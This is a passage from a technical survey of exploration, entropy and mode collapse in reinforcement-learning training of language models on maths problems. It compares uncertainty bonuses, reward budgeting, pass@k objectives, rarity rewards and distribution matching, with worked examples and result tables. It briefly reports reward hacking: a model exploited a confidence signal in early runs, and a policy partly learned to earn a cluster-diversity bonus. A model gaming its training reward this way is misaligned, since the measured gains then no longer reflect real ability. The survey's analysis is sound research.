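CDE's second bonus measures uncertainty about success. It requires PPO, which trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict the reward from a partial response. Dai and colleagues give the critic several output heads on one shared language-model backbone and train each head on a random subset of the data. Because the subsets differ, the heads' estimates should vary more where data are scarce. The bonus for a token is the standard deviation of the heads' estimates after that token.

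Suppose all four heads predict an average reward of 0 for one partial response, meaning that success and failure are equally likely. The bonus is still zero, because the heads agree. For another partial response they predict 0.4, −0.4, 0.4 and −0.4. The average is the same, but the standard deviation is 0.4. The program adds half the standard deviation to the token's advantage, up to a cap of a third of the advantage's size. The bonus here is 0.2, so an advantage of +0.9 becomes +1.1, and one of −0.9 becomes −0.7.

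Dai and colleagues prove that, with enough data and heads, this standard deviation approaches a constant multiple of the square root of an elliptical bonus. The bonus is like RepExp's, but it is computed from features of the current text and the next token instead of whole-response embeddings. For a feature direction seen n times, the standard deviation falls roughly as 1/√n, like a count-based bonus.

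The theorem assumes a *linear MDP*, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of fixed, known features. It also assumes that errors in the observed rewards are independent. A language model's features change as it trains, and all tokens in a response share one reward, so neither assumption holds.

The theorem doesn't explain the gains. Its constant is σ√((1−ζ)/ζ), where σ is the noise in the rewards and ζ is the share of the data each head receives. At ζ = 1, every head trains on the same data and the constant is zero, so any remaining disagreement must come from something other than resampling, such as the heads' random starting weights. The main runs with two and four heads used ζ = 1, and changing ζ hardly affected the results. Four heads averaged 48.4% at ζ = 0.5 and 48.5% at ζ = 1, and 16 heads averaged 48.6% and 48.4%.

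With PPO, average accuracy was 46.5% with one head, 46.6% with two, 48.5% with four, 48.1% with eight and 48.6% with 16. On AIME, 16 heads gained 2.7 points on one year's test and 2.5 on the other. Several heads also give a steadier average estimate of the reward, which PPO uses to compute advantages. Without a run that has several heads but no bonus, we can't tell how much the bonus contributed.

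The disagreement itself did behave like a count-based bonus. It fell steadily during training without a schedule to lower it, and it was smaller on the training problems than on AMC or GPQA.

Heads on a shared backbone can also agree on a value when they have little evidence for it. If the backbone represents a new argument much like a familiar one, every head will give it the familiar one's value. *RewardUQ* (2026), which concerns models that predict rewards, describes a common way to keep heads different, which is to penalize each head for moving away from its own random starting weights. This preserves some disagreement, but it cannot separate arguments that the backbone represents identically.

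This bonus needs a critic, which GRPO lacks, so using it means training another large network. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, the extra network brought little benefit. PPO with 16 critic heads scored 48.6%, barely above plain GRPO and two points below GRPO with the perplexity bonus, though the PPO runs sampled four responses per problem instead of eight.

### Deciding where to explore

GRPO has no critic, but it can estimate how hard a problem is from the share of rollouts that fail. DACE, the method introduced in *Know When to Explore* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), penalises confident responses when more than 40% of a group fails and rewards them when fewer do. With 16 rollouts, the policy explores after four successes (a 75% failure rate) and consolidates what it already does after twelve (25%).

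On easy problems, DACE does the opposite of CDE by rewarding confidence. This softens the penalty for confident errors, and it could make a policy settle sooner on one of several good strategies.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems from DAPO and MATH. Accuracy rose from 14.6% to 17.5% on AIME 2024 and from 15.9% to 17.2% on AIME 2025, but hardly changed on AMC and MATH-500. On AIME 2025, their model's lead over GRPO grew from 1.2 points with 16 samples to 3.3 with 128.

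The evidence for adapting to difficulty is weaker. Penalising confidence on every problem averaged 46.7%, compared with 46.9% for adapting to difficulty with the default threshold and 47.6% with the best one, although it made responses about three times as long. Rewarding confidence on every problem averaged 45.4%. In early runs, the model exploited the confidence signal, so Li and colleagues rescaled confidence within each group and gave no reward to responses containing executable code.

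Uncertainty can also guide which problems the model trains on. *BOTS* (2025) keeps a probability distribution over each problem's success rate and samples from it instead of using the best estimate, so that problems with uncertain estimates sometimes enter the batch. Sampling made the share of useful problems steadier during training, but it mattered less than other settings.

In *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) test how uncertainty at different points in a response affects the outcome. They took correct and wrong responses by Qwen3-4B-Base to 20 maths problems and picked out 32-token stretches where the model was uncertain (high entropy) or confident (low entropy), at similar relative positions. They then restarted each response 64 times from just before the stretch. Restarts of correct responses succeeded 39% of the time from uncertain stretches and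 58% from confident ones. For wrong responses, the rates were 16% and 7%. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. These results support the intuition behind CDE that a model is less likely to repeat a success it was unsure of and more likely to repeat a failure it was confident in.

Their method, EAPO, ties entropy to the sign of the advantage. In correct responses it puts more of the reinforcement on uncertain tokens, and in wrong ones it puts more of the penalty on confident tokens. One token can get up to four times the weight of another, while the average over the response stays the same. They tried every combination on Qwen3-4B-Base, with these average accuracies over six benchmarks:

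| Emphasis in correct responses | Wrong responses: confident tokens | Wrong responses: even | Wrong responses: uncertain tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain tokens | 31.0 | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Even | 26.1 | 24.5 | 22.9 |
| Confident tokens | 24.0 | 23.1 | 22.6 |

The even split in the centre is ordinary GRPO. EAPO, at the top left, gained 6.5 points, and its pass@32 rose from 50.4% to 61.3%. A method can therefore use entropy to distinguish unsure successes from confident failures, provided it treats the two outcomes differently. The gains were much smaller on models already trained to reason, at about 2.0 points for Qwen3-4B and 1.0 for Olmo-3-7B.

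Yeo and colleagues also had language models group the correct solutions by strategy. Within 32 samples per problem, EAPO found 62.2% of the successful strategies that any of the methods had found, 10.6 percentage points more than GRPO. This is more direct evidence about strategies than pass@k or entropy, though it depends on how the judging models distinguished one strategy from another.

### Ensembles and sampled weights

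Training several versions of the policy is another way to obtain epistemic uncertainty without a critic. Riaz and colleagues add five *LoRA adapters*, small sets of trainable weights, to one frozen model. Their bonus is the entropy of the adapters' averaged next-token prediction minus the average of their separate entropies. With two adapters, the bonus would be zero if both split their probability evenly between the same two tokens, and 0.69 if each were certain of a different token.

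The bonus, based on disagreement between adapters, was tested on four mathematical optimisation problems, with Qwen3-8B trained on the problem it was trying to solve. The best solution found was better on three of the four, and correct solutions stayed spread over more families of algorithms. But the adapters were trained on identical data, and without a term that pushed them apart, their disagreement fell to almost nothing within two epochs and the bonus disappeared.

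Each result comes from a single run, and no run used the separating term without the bonus. The bonus also depends on how much the adapters' next-token predictions differ, which is still only an indirect measure of whether a token will lead to a better solution.

*Posterior sampling*, also called Thompson sampling, explores without a bonus by drawing one plausible hypothesis, acting as if it were true, and drawing again later. Options with uncertain value get tried because they look best under some hypotheses. *POETS* (2026) applies this to an ensemble of policies that share a backbone and differ only in adapters on the last layer. The paper acknowledges that this sharing may make the ensemble represent the uncertainty less accurately.

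*Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) samples whole sets of weights instead. Its optimiser learns how much random noise to add to each weight, with less noise where the training loss is more sensitive to changes in that weight. This noise can change which token is most likely, which raising the sampling temperature cannot do. In the best version, C3PO, four noisy policies each generate four of the 16 rollouts in a group.

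C3PO raised average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks from 43.0% to 44.0% on one 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.4% to 46.9% on another, using almost the same amount of compute as GRPO. Using one noisy policy for the whole batch gave 42.7% and 46.2%, so variety within the group seems to matter. The standard errors are between 0.3 and 0.6 points and reflect only the sampling of test answers, so the smaller gain could easily be due to chance.

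## The view that the training objective is at fault, and changes to it

Bonuses for rare answers, unfamiliar reasoning or uncertainty all add an incentive for variety that the outcome reward lacks. A policy that always solves a problem the same way earns as much reward as one that alternates between ten methods. Several researchers therefore attribute premature convergence to the objective itself. They argue that even optimising it perfectly would produce a narrow policy, so better exploration alone can't prevent the narrowing.

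### The policy the objective aims for

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, first consider training without a KL penalty. Even with perfect exploration, the policy that maximizes expected reward produces only the highest-reward response, because any probability on a lower-reward response reduces the expected reward. If several responses tie for the highest reward, the policy can divide its probability among them in any way.

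With a KL penalty of strength β, training maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)}$$

where y is a complete response. Now define a target policy

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into J gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta \log Z$$

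Only the first term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is π\*. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

For two responses a and b, the target gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{ref}(a)}{\pi_{ref}(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

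If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the two responses keep their reference proportions. Suppose the base model solves the divisibility problem correctly by inclusion–exclusion 20% of the time and by counting in blocks 1% of the time:

| Policy | Inclusion–exclusion, correct | Block counting, correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 1% | 79% |
| Target, β = 1 | 40.0% | 2.0% | 58.1% |
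| Target, β = 0.1 | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0.02% |

The target moves nearly all the probability to correct responses when β is small, but the ratio between the two methods stays at 20 to 1.

When β is small, even a small difference in reward has a large effect. With β = 0.001, the value in DeepSeek-R1, a difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If a length penalty reduced block counting's reward by 0.01, block counting would appear in the target about once for every 440,000 uses of inclusion–exclusion.

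GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that the loss of diversity, or *mode collapse*, is the natural result of optimising this objective correctly. They find that weak penalties and equal rewards tend to produce concentrated targets with either direction of the KL divergence. Their remedy, MARA, rescales the rewards so that the target gives substantial probability to every high-reward region. Under the formula for π\*, for example, adding −β log π_ref(y) to the reward of each correct response cancels the reference probability, so all correct responses become equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA improved both diversity and performance in language models and in models that generate chemical structures.

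But the target explains less of the narrowing than the paper's title suggests. With a reward of 0 or 1, the target raises the share of block counting almost fivefold in the example. At β = 0.1, it would raise the success rate on a problem from 1 in 1,000 under the base model to 96%. The target therefore has wider coverage than the base model, so a policy that loses coverage in training has not reached it.

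*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a reason for this failure. A language model usually can't represent the target exactly, so training selects among the policies it can reach. Suppose one reachable policy is varied, with a 99% success rate and a KL divergence of 0.5 from the base model, and another is narrow, with a 99.9% success rate and a divergence of 5. With β = 0.1, the varied policy scores 0.94 and the narrow one 0.50. With β = 0.001, they score 0.9895 and 0.994, so the narrow policy scores higher because its success rate is 0.9 percentage points better. The paper treats this as a qualitative prediction. How often it applies depends on whether narrow policies are in fact slightly more reliable.

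GRPO doesn't exactly optimise this objective. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that adding the KL penalty to the loss as GRPO does gives a biased gradient, because it leaves out the policy's effect on which responses are sampled. For a single choice, the result is the gradient of the opposite divergence, D_KL(π_ref‖π). The best policy then still keeps equally rewarded responses in their reference proportions, but the total probability of wrong responses falls only to a little under β instead of becoming exponentially small. Shah and colleagues obtained better models when they corrected the bias. Many recent systems set β to zero, so the objective has the same value whether a policy uses one correct method or ten.

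### How much each problem counts

The simplest changes to the objective alter how much easy and hard problems contribute. Let p be the policy's success rate on a problem. Instead of maximising the average of p over problems, training can maximise the average of some function f(p). By the chain rule, the gradient for each problem is

$$\nabla f(p) = f'(p)\,\nabla p$$

so f′(p) is the weight that the objective gives to improving that problem. For ordinary expected reward, the weight is always 1. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which in a very large group is √(p(1−p)), so its weight is 1/√(p(1−p)). For pass@8, f(p) is 1 − (1−p)⁸ and the weight is 8(1−p)⁷. *Reward budgeting*, introduced by Jia and colleagues, shares a fixed total reward among the correct rollouts in a group:

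| Objective | Weight at p = 0.1 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 3.33 | 2 | 3.33 |
| Reward budgeting, groups of 8 | 5.22 | 1.98 | 1.11 |
| Pass@8 | 3.83 | 0.0625 | 0.0000008 |

GRPO gives equal weight to problems that the policy almost always solves and problems that it almost never solves. Reward budgeting and pass@8 give more weight to hard problems, and pass@8 gives almost no weight to problems that the policy solves half the time.

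Within one problem, none of these objectives rewards a rare correct strategy more than a common one. The weight multiplies the whole gradient of p, so it scales the updates to all strategies by the same factor. The policy therefore still drifts towards one of several equally good strategies.

The weights can still protect a strategy that is needed on other problems. Suppose 60% of problems yield only to method A and 40% only to method B, and the policy can't tell which kind it has been given. It has to choose one probability q of using A on every problem. The best q depends on the objective:

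| Objective | Best share of method A | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward or GRPO | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Reward budgeting, groups of 8 | 61% | 52% | 99.2% |
| Pass@8 | 51% | 50% | 99.6% |

GRPO's weights are the same at p and 1 − p, so they cancel in this example and the more common kind of problem determines the outcome. Under reward budgeting and pass@8, the policy keeps both methods, because the first few successes on the neglected problems count for more than further successes on the others. Keeping both lowers pass@1 by eight to ten points. A policy that learned to recognise the two kinds of problem would avoid this trade-off.

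### Reward budgeting

For each group of rollouts, Jia and colleagues subtract the lowest reward from every reward and skip the group if all the results are zero. Otherwise they divide the results by their sum, so that the rewards add up to 1, and then subtract the group's mean. If k of G rollouts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1/k − 1/G and each wrong one has −1/G.

The average update, before clipping, is the exact gradient of

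$$f(p) = \sum_{m=1}^{G-1}\frac{1-(1-p)^m}{m}, \qquad f'(p) = \frac{1-(1-p)^{G-1}}{p}$$

Each 1 − (1−p)^m is pass@m. With groups of eight, reward budgeting therefore maximises pass@1 plus half of pass@2, a third of pass@3, and so on up to a seventh of pass@7. This is why its weights favour hard problems but, unlike those of pass@8, do not neglect easy ones. As groups grow, the objective approaches log p, apart from a constant.

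Jia and colleagues describe the pressure on the policy with a *sharpness factor*, κ = (r⁺ − r⁻)/β, where r⁺ and r⁻ are the rewards of a better and a worse response. It is the exponent in the target's odds ratio. When they substitute each algorithm's advantages for the rewards, with β = 0.001, they obtain:

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Budgeted advantages, correct / wrong | κ | GRPO advantages, correct / wrong | κ |
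|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.88 / −0.13 | 1,000 | +2.65 / −0.38 | 3,024 |
| 4 | +0.13 / −0.13 | 250 | +1.00 / −1.00 | 2,000 |
| 7 | +0.02 / −0.13 | 143 | +0.38 / −2.65 | 3,024 |

GRPO's sharpness is highest when the policy almost always or almost never solves a problem. With reward budgeting, sharpness falls steadily as the policy's success rate rises.

These values describe an idealised target, and real updates change the policy far less. Without a KL penalty, κ is infinite, yet training still takes many steps. Jia and colleagues therefore also measure an effective version of κ, which is how much one update changes the log-odds between the best and worst responses in a group.

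Lower sharpness is not always better. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with Dr. GRPO at κ values of 200, 2,000 and 5,000. Higher values led to earlier plateaus, but lower ones slowed learning and reduced final accuracy. The runs varied both reward scale and penalty strength, so they don't isolate the effect of κ. The case for reward budgeting is that it reduces the pressure only where the policy already succeeds.

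They then added reward budgeting to six existing methods, including GSPO, which clips the probability ratio of a whole response instead of each token. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 10,000 problems from the DAPO dataset, using groups of eight, until validation accuracy levelled off. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks and one in physics:

| Existing method | Qwen3-8B | Change with reward budgeting | Llama-3.2-3B, pass@8 | Change with reward budgeting |
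|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 59.87 | +6.66 | 19.75 | +4.11 |
| Dr. GRPO | 60.10 | +3.21 | 24.71 | +5.80 |
| GSPO | 59.44 | +4.21 | 22.57 | +4.01 |
| DAPO | 61.94 | +4.66 | 23.95 | +2.90 |
| Clip-Cov | 57.98 | +4.37 | 23.26 | +4.77 |
| KL-Cov | 61.11 | +4.92 | 25.12 | +4.82 |

With reward budgeting, 57 of the 60 individual benchmark scores rose, two stayed the same and one fell by 0.2 points. Because training continued until each method levelled off, the higher scores fit the definition of premature convergence. Policy entropy was usually lower with reward budgeting, so the gains didn't come from extra randomness.

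The consistency is more persuasive than the size of any one gain. Jia and colleagues trained each combination once, and the largest AIME gains, of 10 points, amount to three problems out of 30. They describe the Qwen3-8B scores as mean accuracy over eight responses per problem. But every AIME score corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 30, and every AMC score to a whole number out of 40, which is extremely unlikely for such averages. The scores may instead come from one response per problem, or count a problem as solved if any of the eight responses was correct.

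The improvement depended little on the KL penalty. With GRPO on Qwen3-8B, removing the penalty changed the average from 59.9% to 60.3%. Adding reward budgeting raised it to 66.5% with the penalty and 65.7% without. These results support reweighting problems more than they support the theory about the target, which relies on the penalty.

### Training for pass@k and max@k

If users will sample several responses and keep the best, training can maximise pass@k directly. *Max@k* extends this to graded rewards, such as the quality of a delivery route, by maximising the expected highest reward among k responses.

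Credit is hard to assign because k responses jointly earn one reward. An existing method, PKPO, credits a response with its *expected improvement*, the average amount by which it beats the best of k − 1 others from its group. Suppose two of eight responses are correct and k = 4. A correct response improves on three others only if they are all wrong, which is true of 20 of the 35 possible sets, so its credit is 20/35 = 0.57. A wrong response gets zero. The updates are right on average, but because no credit is negative, individual updates reinforce whatever the policy happened to sample and vary a lot.

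The usual remedy is to subtract the average credit of the other rollouts. Here, that biases the gradient, because each rollout also serves as a comparison in calculating the others' credits. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori et al., 2026) removes this bias with a *leave-two-out* baseline. To find the baseline for rollout i, the method recalculates every other rollout's credit, leaving both i and the rollout being credited out of the comparisons.

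When a correct rollout in the example is set aside, one correct rollout and six wrong ones remain. The correct one therefore has a credit of 1 and the wrong ones have zero, which makes the baseline 1/7 = 0.14. The advantage of the rollout set aside is 0.57 − 0.14 = +0.43. The same procedure gives −0.14 for a wrong rollout, and the eight advantages add up to zero.

A rollout's advantage is the chance that a set of four containing it includes a success, minus the chance that a set of four drawn from the other seven does. For a correct rollout, that is 1 − 0.57. Once five of the eight are correct, every set of four contains a success and all the advantages are zero. Pass@4 training therefore does not make a moderately reliable policy more reliable.

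Takashiro and colleagues' method, MaxPO, reduced gradient variance by an average of 77.4% compared with PKPO on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 was 5.2% higher than with PKPO for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% higher for the Llama model. Because PKPO also optimises max@k, these gains show the value of a steadier gradient estimate, not the benefit of switching from expected reward to pass@k. However, Takashiro and colleagues report that MaxPO also consistently outperformed GRPO.

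### Rank bias and the unlikeliness reward

Other changes give rare correct responses more reward than common correct responses to the same problem. He, Fried and Welleck (2025) tested this in *Rewarding the Unlikely* on formal mathematics, where the model writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A lucky guess can't pass as a proof, which removes one of the main doubts about coverage on AIME.

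They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT on 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each, and tested it on 200 others. GRPO improved pass@k up to about 16 attempts but fell below the base model at large k (the maximum was 512). Solutions with a probability of about 1 in 512 matter most at k = 512, because more common ones would be found anyway.

To see how training affected rare solutions, He and colleagues ranked the responses in each group by their probability before training, then checked which correct ones had become more likely by the end. Training had often raised the probability of the highest-ranked correct proofs but almost never that of the lowest-ranked. They call this *rank bias* and also found it in a small artificial task with 128 possible actions.

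GRPO's formula doesn't favour likely responses, so some researchers suspect that the optimiser introduces a bias towards them. But the bandit model already predicts much of this effect, because its updates, on average, favour correct options that are already common.

Their *unlikeliness reward* multiplies the reward of a correct response by

$$1 - 0.25\,\frac{G - \text{rank}}{G}$$

where the most likely response in the group has rank 0. Wrong responses still get zero. In a group of eight, a correct response earns 0.75 if it is the most likely and 0.97 if it is the least likely. If these two are the only successes, their advantages are +1.42 and +2.00, instead of +1.73 each.

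He et al. skip groups in which all the responses are correct or all are wrong, so that rarity alone never drives an update. Training can still discourage a correct response, although they say that correctness decides whether a response is reinforced. If 31 responses in a group of 32 are correct and the failure is the least likely, the mean reward is 0.84. The most likely correct proof earns 0.75, which is below the mean, so the update makes it less likely.

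They also found that making more updates on each batch reduces the harm from rank bias. Likely proofs soon reach the clipping limit, and the remaining updates then act mostly on rare ones. These are the numbers of training theorems solved during a single pass through the data:

| Method | Theorems solved, out of 9,600 |
|---|---|
| Base model, no training | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO, two updates on each sample | 8,008 |
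| Unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward, two updates on each sample | 8,065 |

On the test theorems, the unlikeliness reward clearly improved pass@k at large k and slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2. The modified runs also used a KL penalty five times as strong as plain GRPO's. In a control run with only the stronger penalty, pass@k didn't fall but barely improved on the base model's, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the gain.

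The benefit was smaller outside the training distribution. After training on a larger set of theorems, the full recipe reached a pass@128 of 50.6% on the miniF2F benchmark, compared with 49.2% for the base model and 51.2% for DeepSeek's own reinforcement-learning version. Like other likelihood-based bonuses, the reward can favour unusual notation.

Training only on wrong responses avoids ranking the correct ones against each other. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which penalising only wrong responses improved pass@k at every k, while reinforcing only correct ones reduced diversity. The bandit model suggests that this happens because lowering a wrong strategy's logit multiplies the probabilities of all the others by the same factor, so the correct strategies keep their relative proportions. This preserves rare correct strategies but doesn't make them more common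 relative to the other correct ones.

### Equal shares for different solutions

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and divides an outcome's reward by its probability under the policy. It argues that a KL penalty merely opposes the pressure to collapse, whereas this division removes it. If the program treats the divisor as a fixed number, the average update is the gradient of

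$$\sum_o r(o)\log p(o)$$

where o is an outcome and p(o) its probability. This sum is largest when the probabilities are proportional to the rewards, so equally good outcomes end up equally likely. The cost is unstable updates, since one sample of an outcome with a probability of 0.001 has 1,000 times its normal reward.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *G2RPO*, apply a similar idea to groups of solutions. They convert each correct rollout into an embedding and sort the embeddings into clusters, which they treat as different approaches. If there are K clusters and a cluster contains a share y of the correct rollouts, each of its members gets a bonus of

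$$\lambda\left(\frac{1}{K\,y} - 1\right)$$

on top of its GRPO advantage. On average, this lowers the logits of clusters with more than an equal share and raises those of the others. Rad and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, a strong enough bonus reverses GRPO's drift towards one correct approach and makes equal shares stable.

At their usual setting, λ = 1.5, the bonus can outweigh the positive GRPO advantage of a correct answer. Suppose seven of eight rollouts are correct, six by inclusion–exclusion and one by counting in blocks. If the clustering separates the two methods, the bonuses are −0.63 and +3.75. Adding the GRPO advantage of +0.38 gives −0.25 for inclusion–exclusion and +4.13 for the block count. Training therefore discourages the common method, though it is correct, and promotes the rare one. This could slow the decline of wrong answers, so Rad and colleagues also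 adjust the advantages of wrong rollouts. Without this adjustment, errors declined more slowly in the middle of training.

They trained two models on the DAPO problems with groups of 16 and no KL penalty:

| Model and measure | Base model | GRPO | G2RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 52.1% | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2025 | 38.7% | 46.7% | 48.9% |
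| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, correct clusters per problem | 2.35 | 1.97 | 6.40 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base, AIME 2024 | 13.8% | 45.9% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base, AIME 2025 | 9.2% | 37.5% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base, correct clusters per problem | 3.36 | 1.45 | 10.25 |

Accuracy rose on all four tests, which is encouraging for a method that penalises common solutions. The largest gain is uncertain because the paper's training curve for that run ends at 52.2% instead of 53.8%.

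The number of clusters is weak evidence of new strategies. Few competition problems can be solved in ten distinct ways, so many of the clusters probably differ only in wording or presentation. G2RPO also rewards responses for belonging to small clusters, so a rise in the number of clusters is partly a sign that the policy learned to earn that reward.

### Matching a distribution

*Distribution matching* aims to train the policy to sample responses in proportion to some function of their rewards, instead of maximising reward. FlowRL learns the normalising constant Z to build such a target. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that FlowRL still minimises the *reverse* KL divergence, D_KL(π‖π\*), which averages over the policy's own samples. Because a policy rarely samples the parts of the target it ignores, they expect it to settle on one solution. The *forward* divergence,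 D_KL(π\*‖π), averages over the target and heavily penalises anything the policy leaves out. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) also attributes falling pass@k to the reverse divergence and proposes alternatives.

The direction of the divergence matters less than this argument implies. Both divergences are zero only when the policy equals the target, so they lead to different policies only if training can't reach the target. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the shape of the target matters too, and a forward divergence would reproduce a narrow target.

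Sampling from the full target is impractical, so Li and colleagues' method, DMPO, builds a small target from the rollouts in each group. Rollout i has a target share of

$$\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}$$

where α controls how strongly the target favours high rewards. With α = 1 and two of eight rollouts correct, each correct one has a share of 24% and each wrong one 9%. DMPO calculates the policy's own shares from the average log-probability per token and adds the mean squared difference between the two sets of shares to the GRPO loss. Two correct rollouts have equal target shares even if the policy finds one of them less likely.

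Averaging over tokens keeps long responses from having negligible shares, but it also weakens the match. If two 1,000-token responses differ by 0.01 in average log-probability, their shares differ by only 1%, but the policy is 22,000 times as likely to produce one as the other. Li and colleagues state that a perfect match would make the policy sample responses in proportion to e^(r/α). This doesn't follow when responses differ in length, because responses with equal averages can then have very different total probabilities.

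They tested DMPO mainly on hard optimisation tasks, such as finding short routes through many cities, where a policy that settles on its first valid solution misses better ones. Solution quality relative to a strong conventional solver was 43.9% with DMPO and 40.1% with GRPO on text problems, and 43.1% and 38.4% on visual ones. The improvement in mathematical reasoning was smaller, at 2.0%. DMPO weakens the pressure towards correct answers, because its target leaves probability on every sampled response, including the wrong ones. In the example with two correct rollouts, the six wrong ones together receive 52% of the target probability.

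## Does low entropy cause the plateau or only accompany it?

STARE and Entrocraft kept models improving past GRPO's plateau by keeping entropy up, but models trained with reward budgeting also improved past it while their entropy mostly fell. To find out whether low entropy causes the plateau, researchers have to change entropy and see whether the plateau moves.

If lost entropy causes the plateau, raising entropy should lead the policy to sample more kinds of solution, reinforce the rare ones that succeed, and level off at a higher accuracy. Under the rival explanations, there should be little or no gain. If the base model sets the limit, the extra samples contain nothing it couldn't already produce. If undirected search is the problem, the extra samples are mostly old mistakes in new words. If the objective is the problem, training narrows the policy again.

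Every method of raising entropy also changes something else in training. An entropy bonus changes the gradient at every token, a higher sampling temperature changes the training data, and a wider clipping range changes which updates are clipped. A gain could come from one of these side effects, and a failure could mean only that the added entropy was not useful.

Cui and colleagues' formula links accuracy to entropy through two constants, so if entropy rises and then falls back, accuracy should end where it would have ended anyway. Only their broader claim, that more entropy leads training to better solutions, predicts a higher plateau.

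### Raising entropy for 500 steps

Jia and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B three times, for 1,000 steps each. The first run used ordinary GRPO throughout. The second added 0.01 times the policy's entropy to the objective for the first 500 steps, and the third added 0.01 times each response's entropy to its reward over the same period. Both then used ordinary GRPO for the remaining 500 steps.

Both bonuses raised entropy, by different amounts, but the two runs were less accurate than the baseline at first. After the bonuses ended, the runs' accuracy caught up with the baseline's and levelled off no higher.

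This is evidence against the idea that variety early in training determines the final result. If the bonuses had preserved useful but rare methods until step 500, ordinary GRPO could then have reinforced them. Either the bonuses preserved few such methods, or the later training did not reinforce them.

The bonuses stopped halfway, so the experiment doesn't test what would have happened if entropy had stayed high. A policy may need to sample a rare method for a long time before the method becomes reliable. Jia and colleagues also measured validation accuracy with one answer per problem, always choosing the most likely token, so they would have missed a gain in coverage. They accept that other ways of raising entropy might work. Cui and colleagues had already found a uniform bonus ineffective, so its failure here is only weak evidence against more selective methods.

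### Averages and single runs

Jia and colleagues also argue that the usual plots exaggerate the link. These plots average many runs (11 in Cui and colleagues' paper and 12 in one of Jia and colleagues' own plots), and an average can show a pattern that some runs don't follow. Suppose accuracy rises from 40% to 60% in each of two runs, while entropy falls from 0.4 to zero in one and stays at 0.4 in the other. Average entropy halves as accuracy rises, even though one run improved without losing any entropy.

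When they plotted entropy separately for five methods, it followed quite different paths. But they compared these paths with accuracy averaged over the methods, so the plot doesn't show whether each method's accuracy followed its own entropy. Cui and colleagues also fitted their formula within individual runs, where averaging over runs can't explain the close fit. The argument is therefore a fair warning about the plots, but it doesn't undermine the main evidence from Cui and colleagues.

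A regression by Jia and colleagues gives the argument some further support. They used entropy to predict accuracy ten steps later in three Dr. GRPO runs with different sharpness factors. When they added the sharpness factor as a predictor, the coefficient on entropy shrank substantially, so differences between runs explained much of the apparent link. The regression doesn't account for how far training had progressed, so it can't identify a cause.

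Reward budgeting raised accuracy on Qwen3-8B while usually lowering entropy, which is harder to explain if low entropy causes the plateau. A higher plateau therefore doesn't require higher average entropy. It could still require a particular kind of variety, because a policy that solves more problems may lose entropy simply by making fewer mistakes.

### What total entropy combines

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* separates these possibilities with an exact formula. Let Y be a complete response and p the chance that it is correct. The response determines whether the checker accepts it, so

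$$H(Y) = h(p) + (1-p)\,H(Y\mid \text{failure}) + p\,H(Y\mid \text{success})$$

$$h(p) = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

The term h(p) is uncertainty about success. The other two terms are the variety among failures and among successes, each weighted by how often that outcome occurs. Variety among successes divides further into the choice of strategy and the choice of wording within a strategy. (The paper also separates correct answers with sound reasoning from those with faulty reasoning.)

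Suppose a policy solves the divisibility problem half the time. Of its correct solutions, 80% use inclusion–exclusion and 20% count in blocks, and each method has 100 equally likely wordings. Its failures are spread evenly over 500 texts. After training, it succeeds 90% of the time, and its remaining failures are as varied as before. The table compares two possible results. In one, the policy keeps both strategies in the same proportions but has only ten wordings of each. In the other, it has lost block counting and has 17 wordings of inclusion–exclusion:

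| Contribution to entropy, in nats | Before training | Both strategies kept | Block counting lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about success | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Variety among failures | 3.11 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Choice of correct strategy | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Wording of correct solutions | 2.30 | 2.07 | 2.55 |
| Total | 6.35 | 3.47 | 3.50 |
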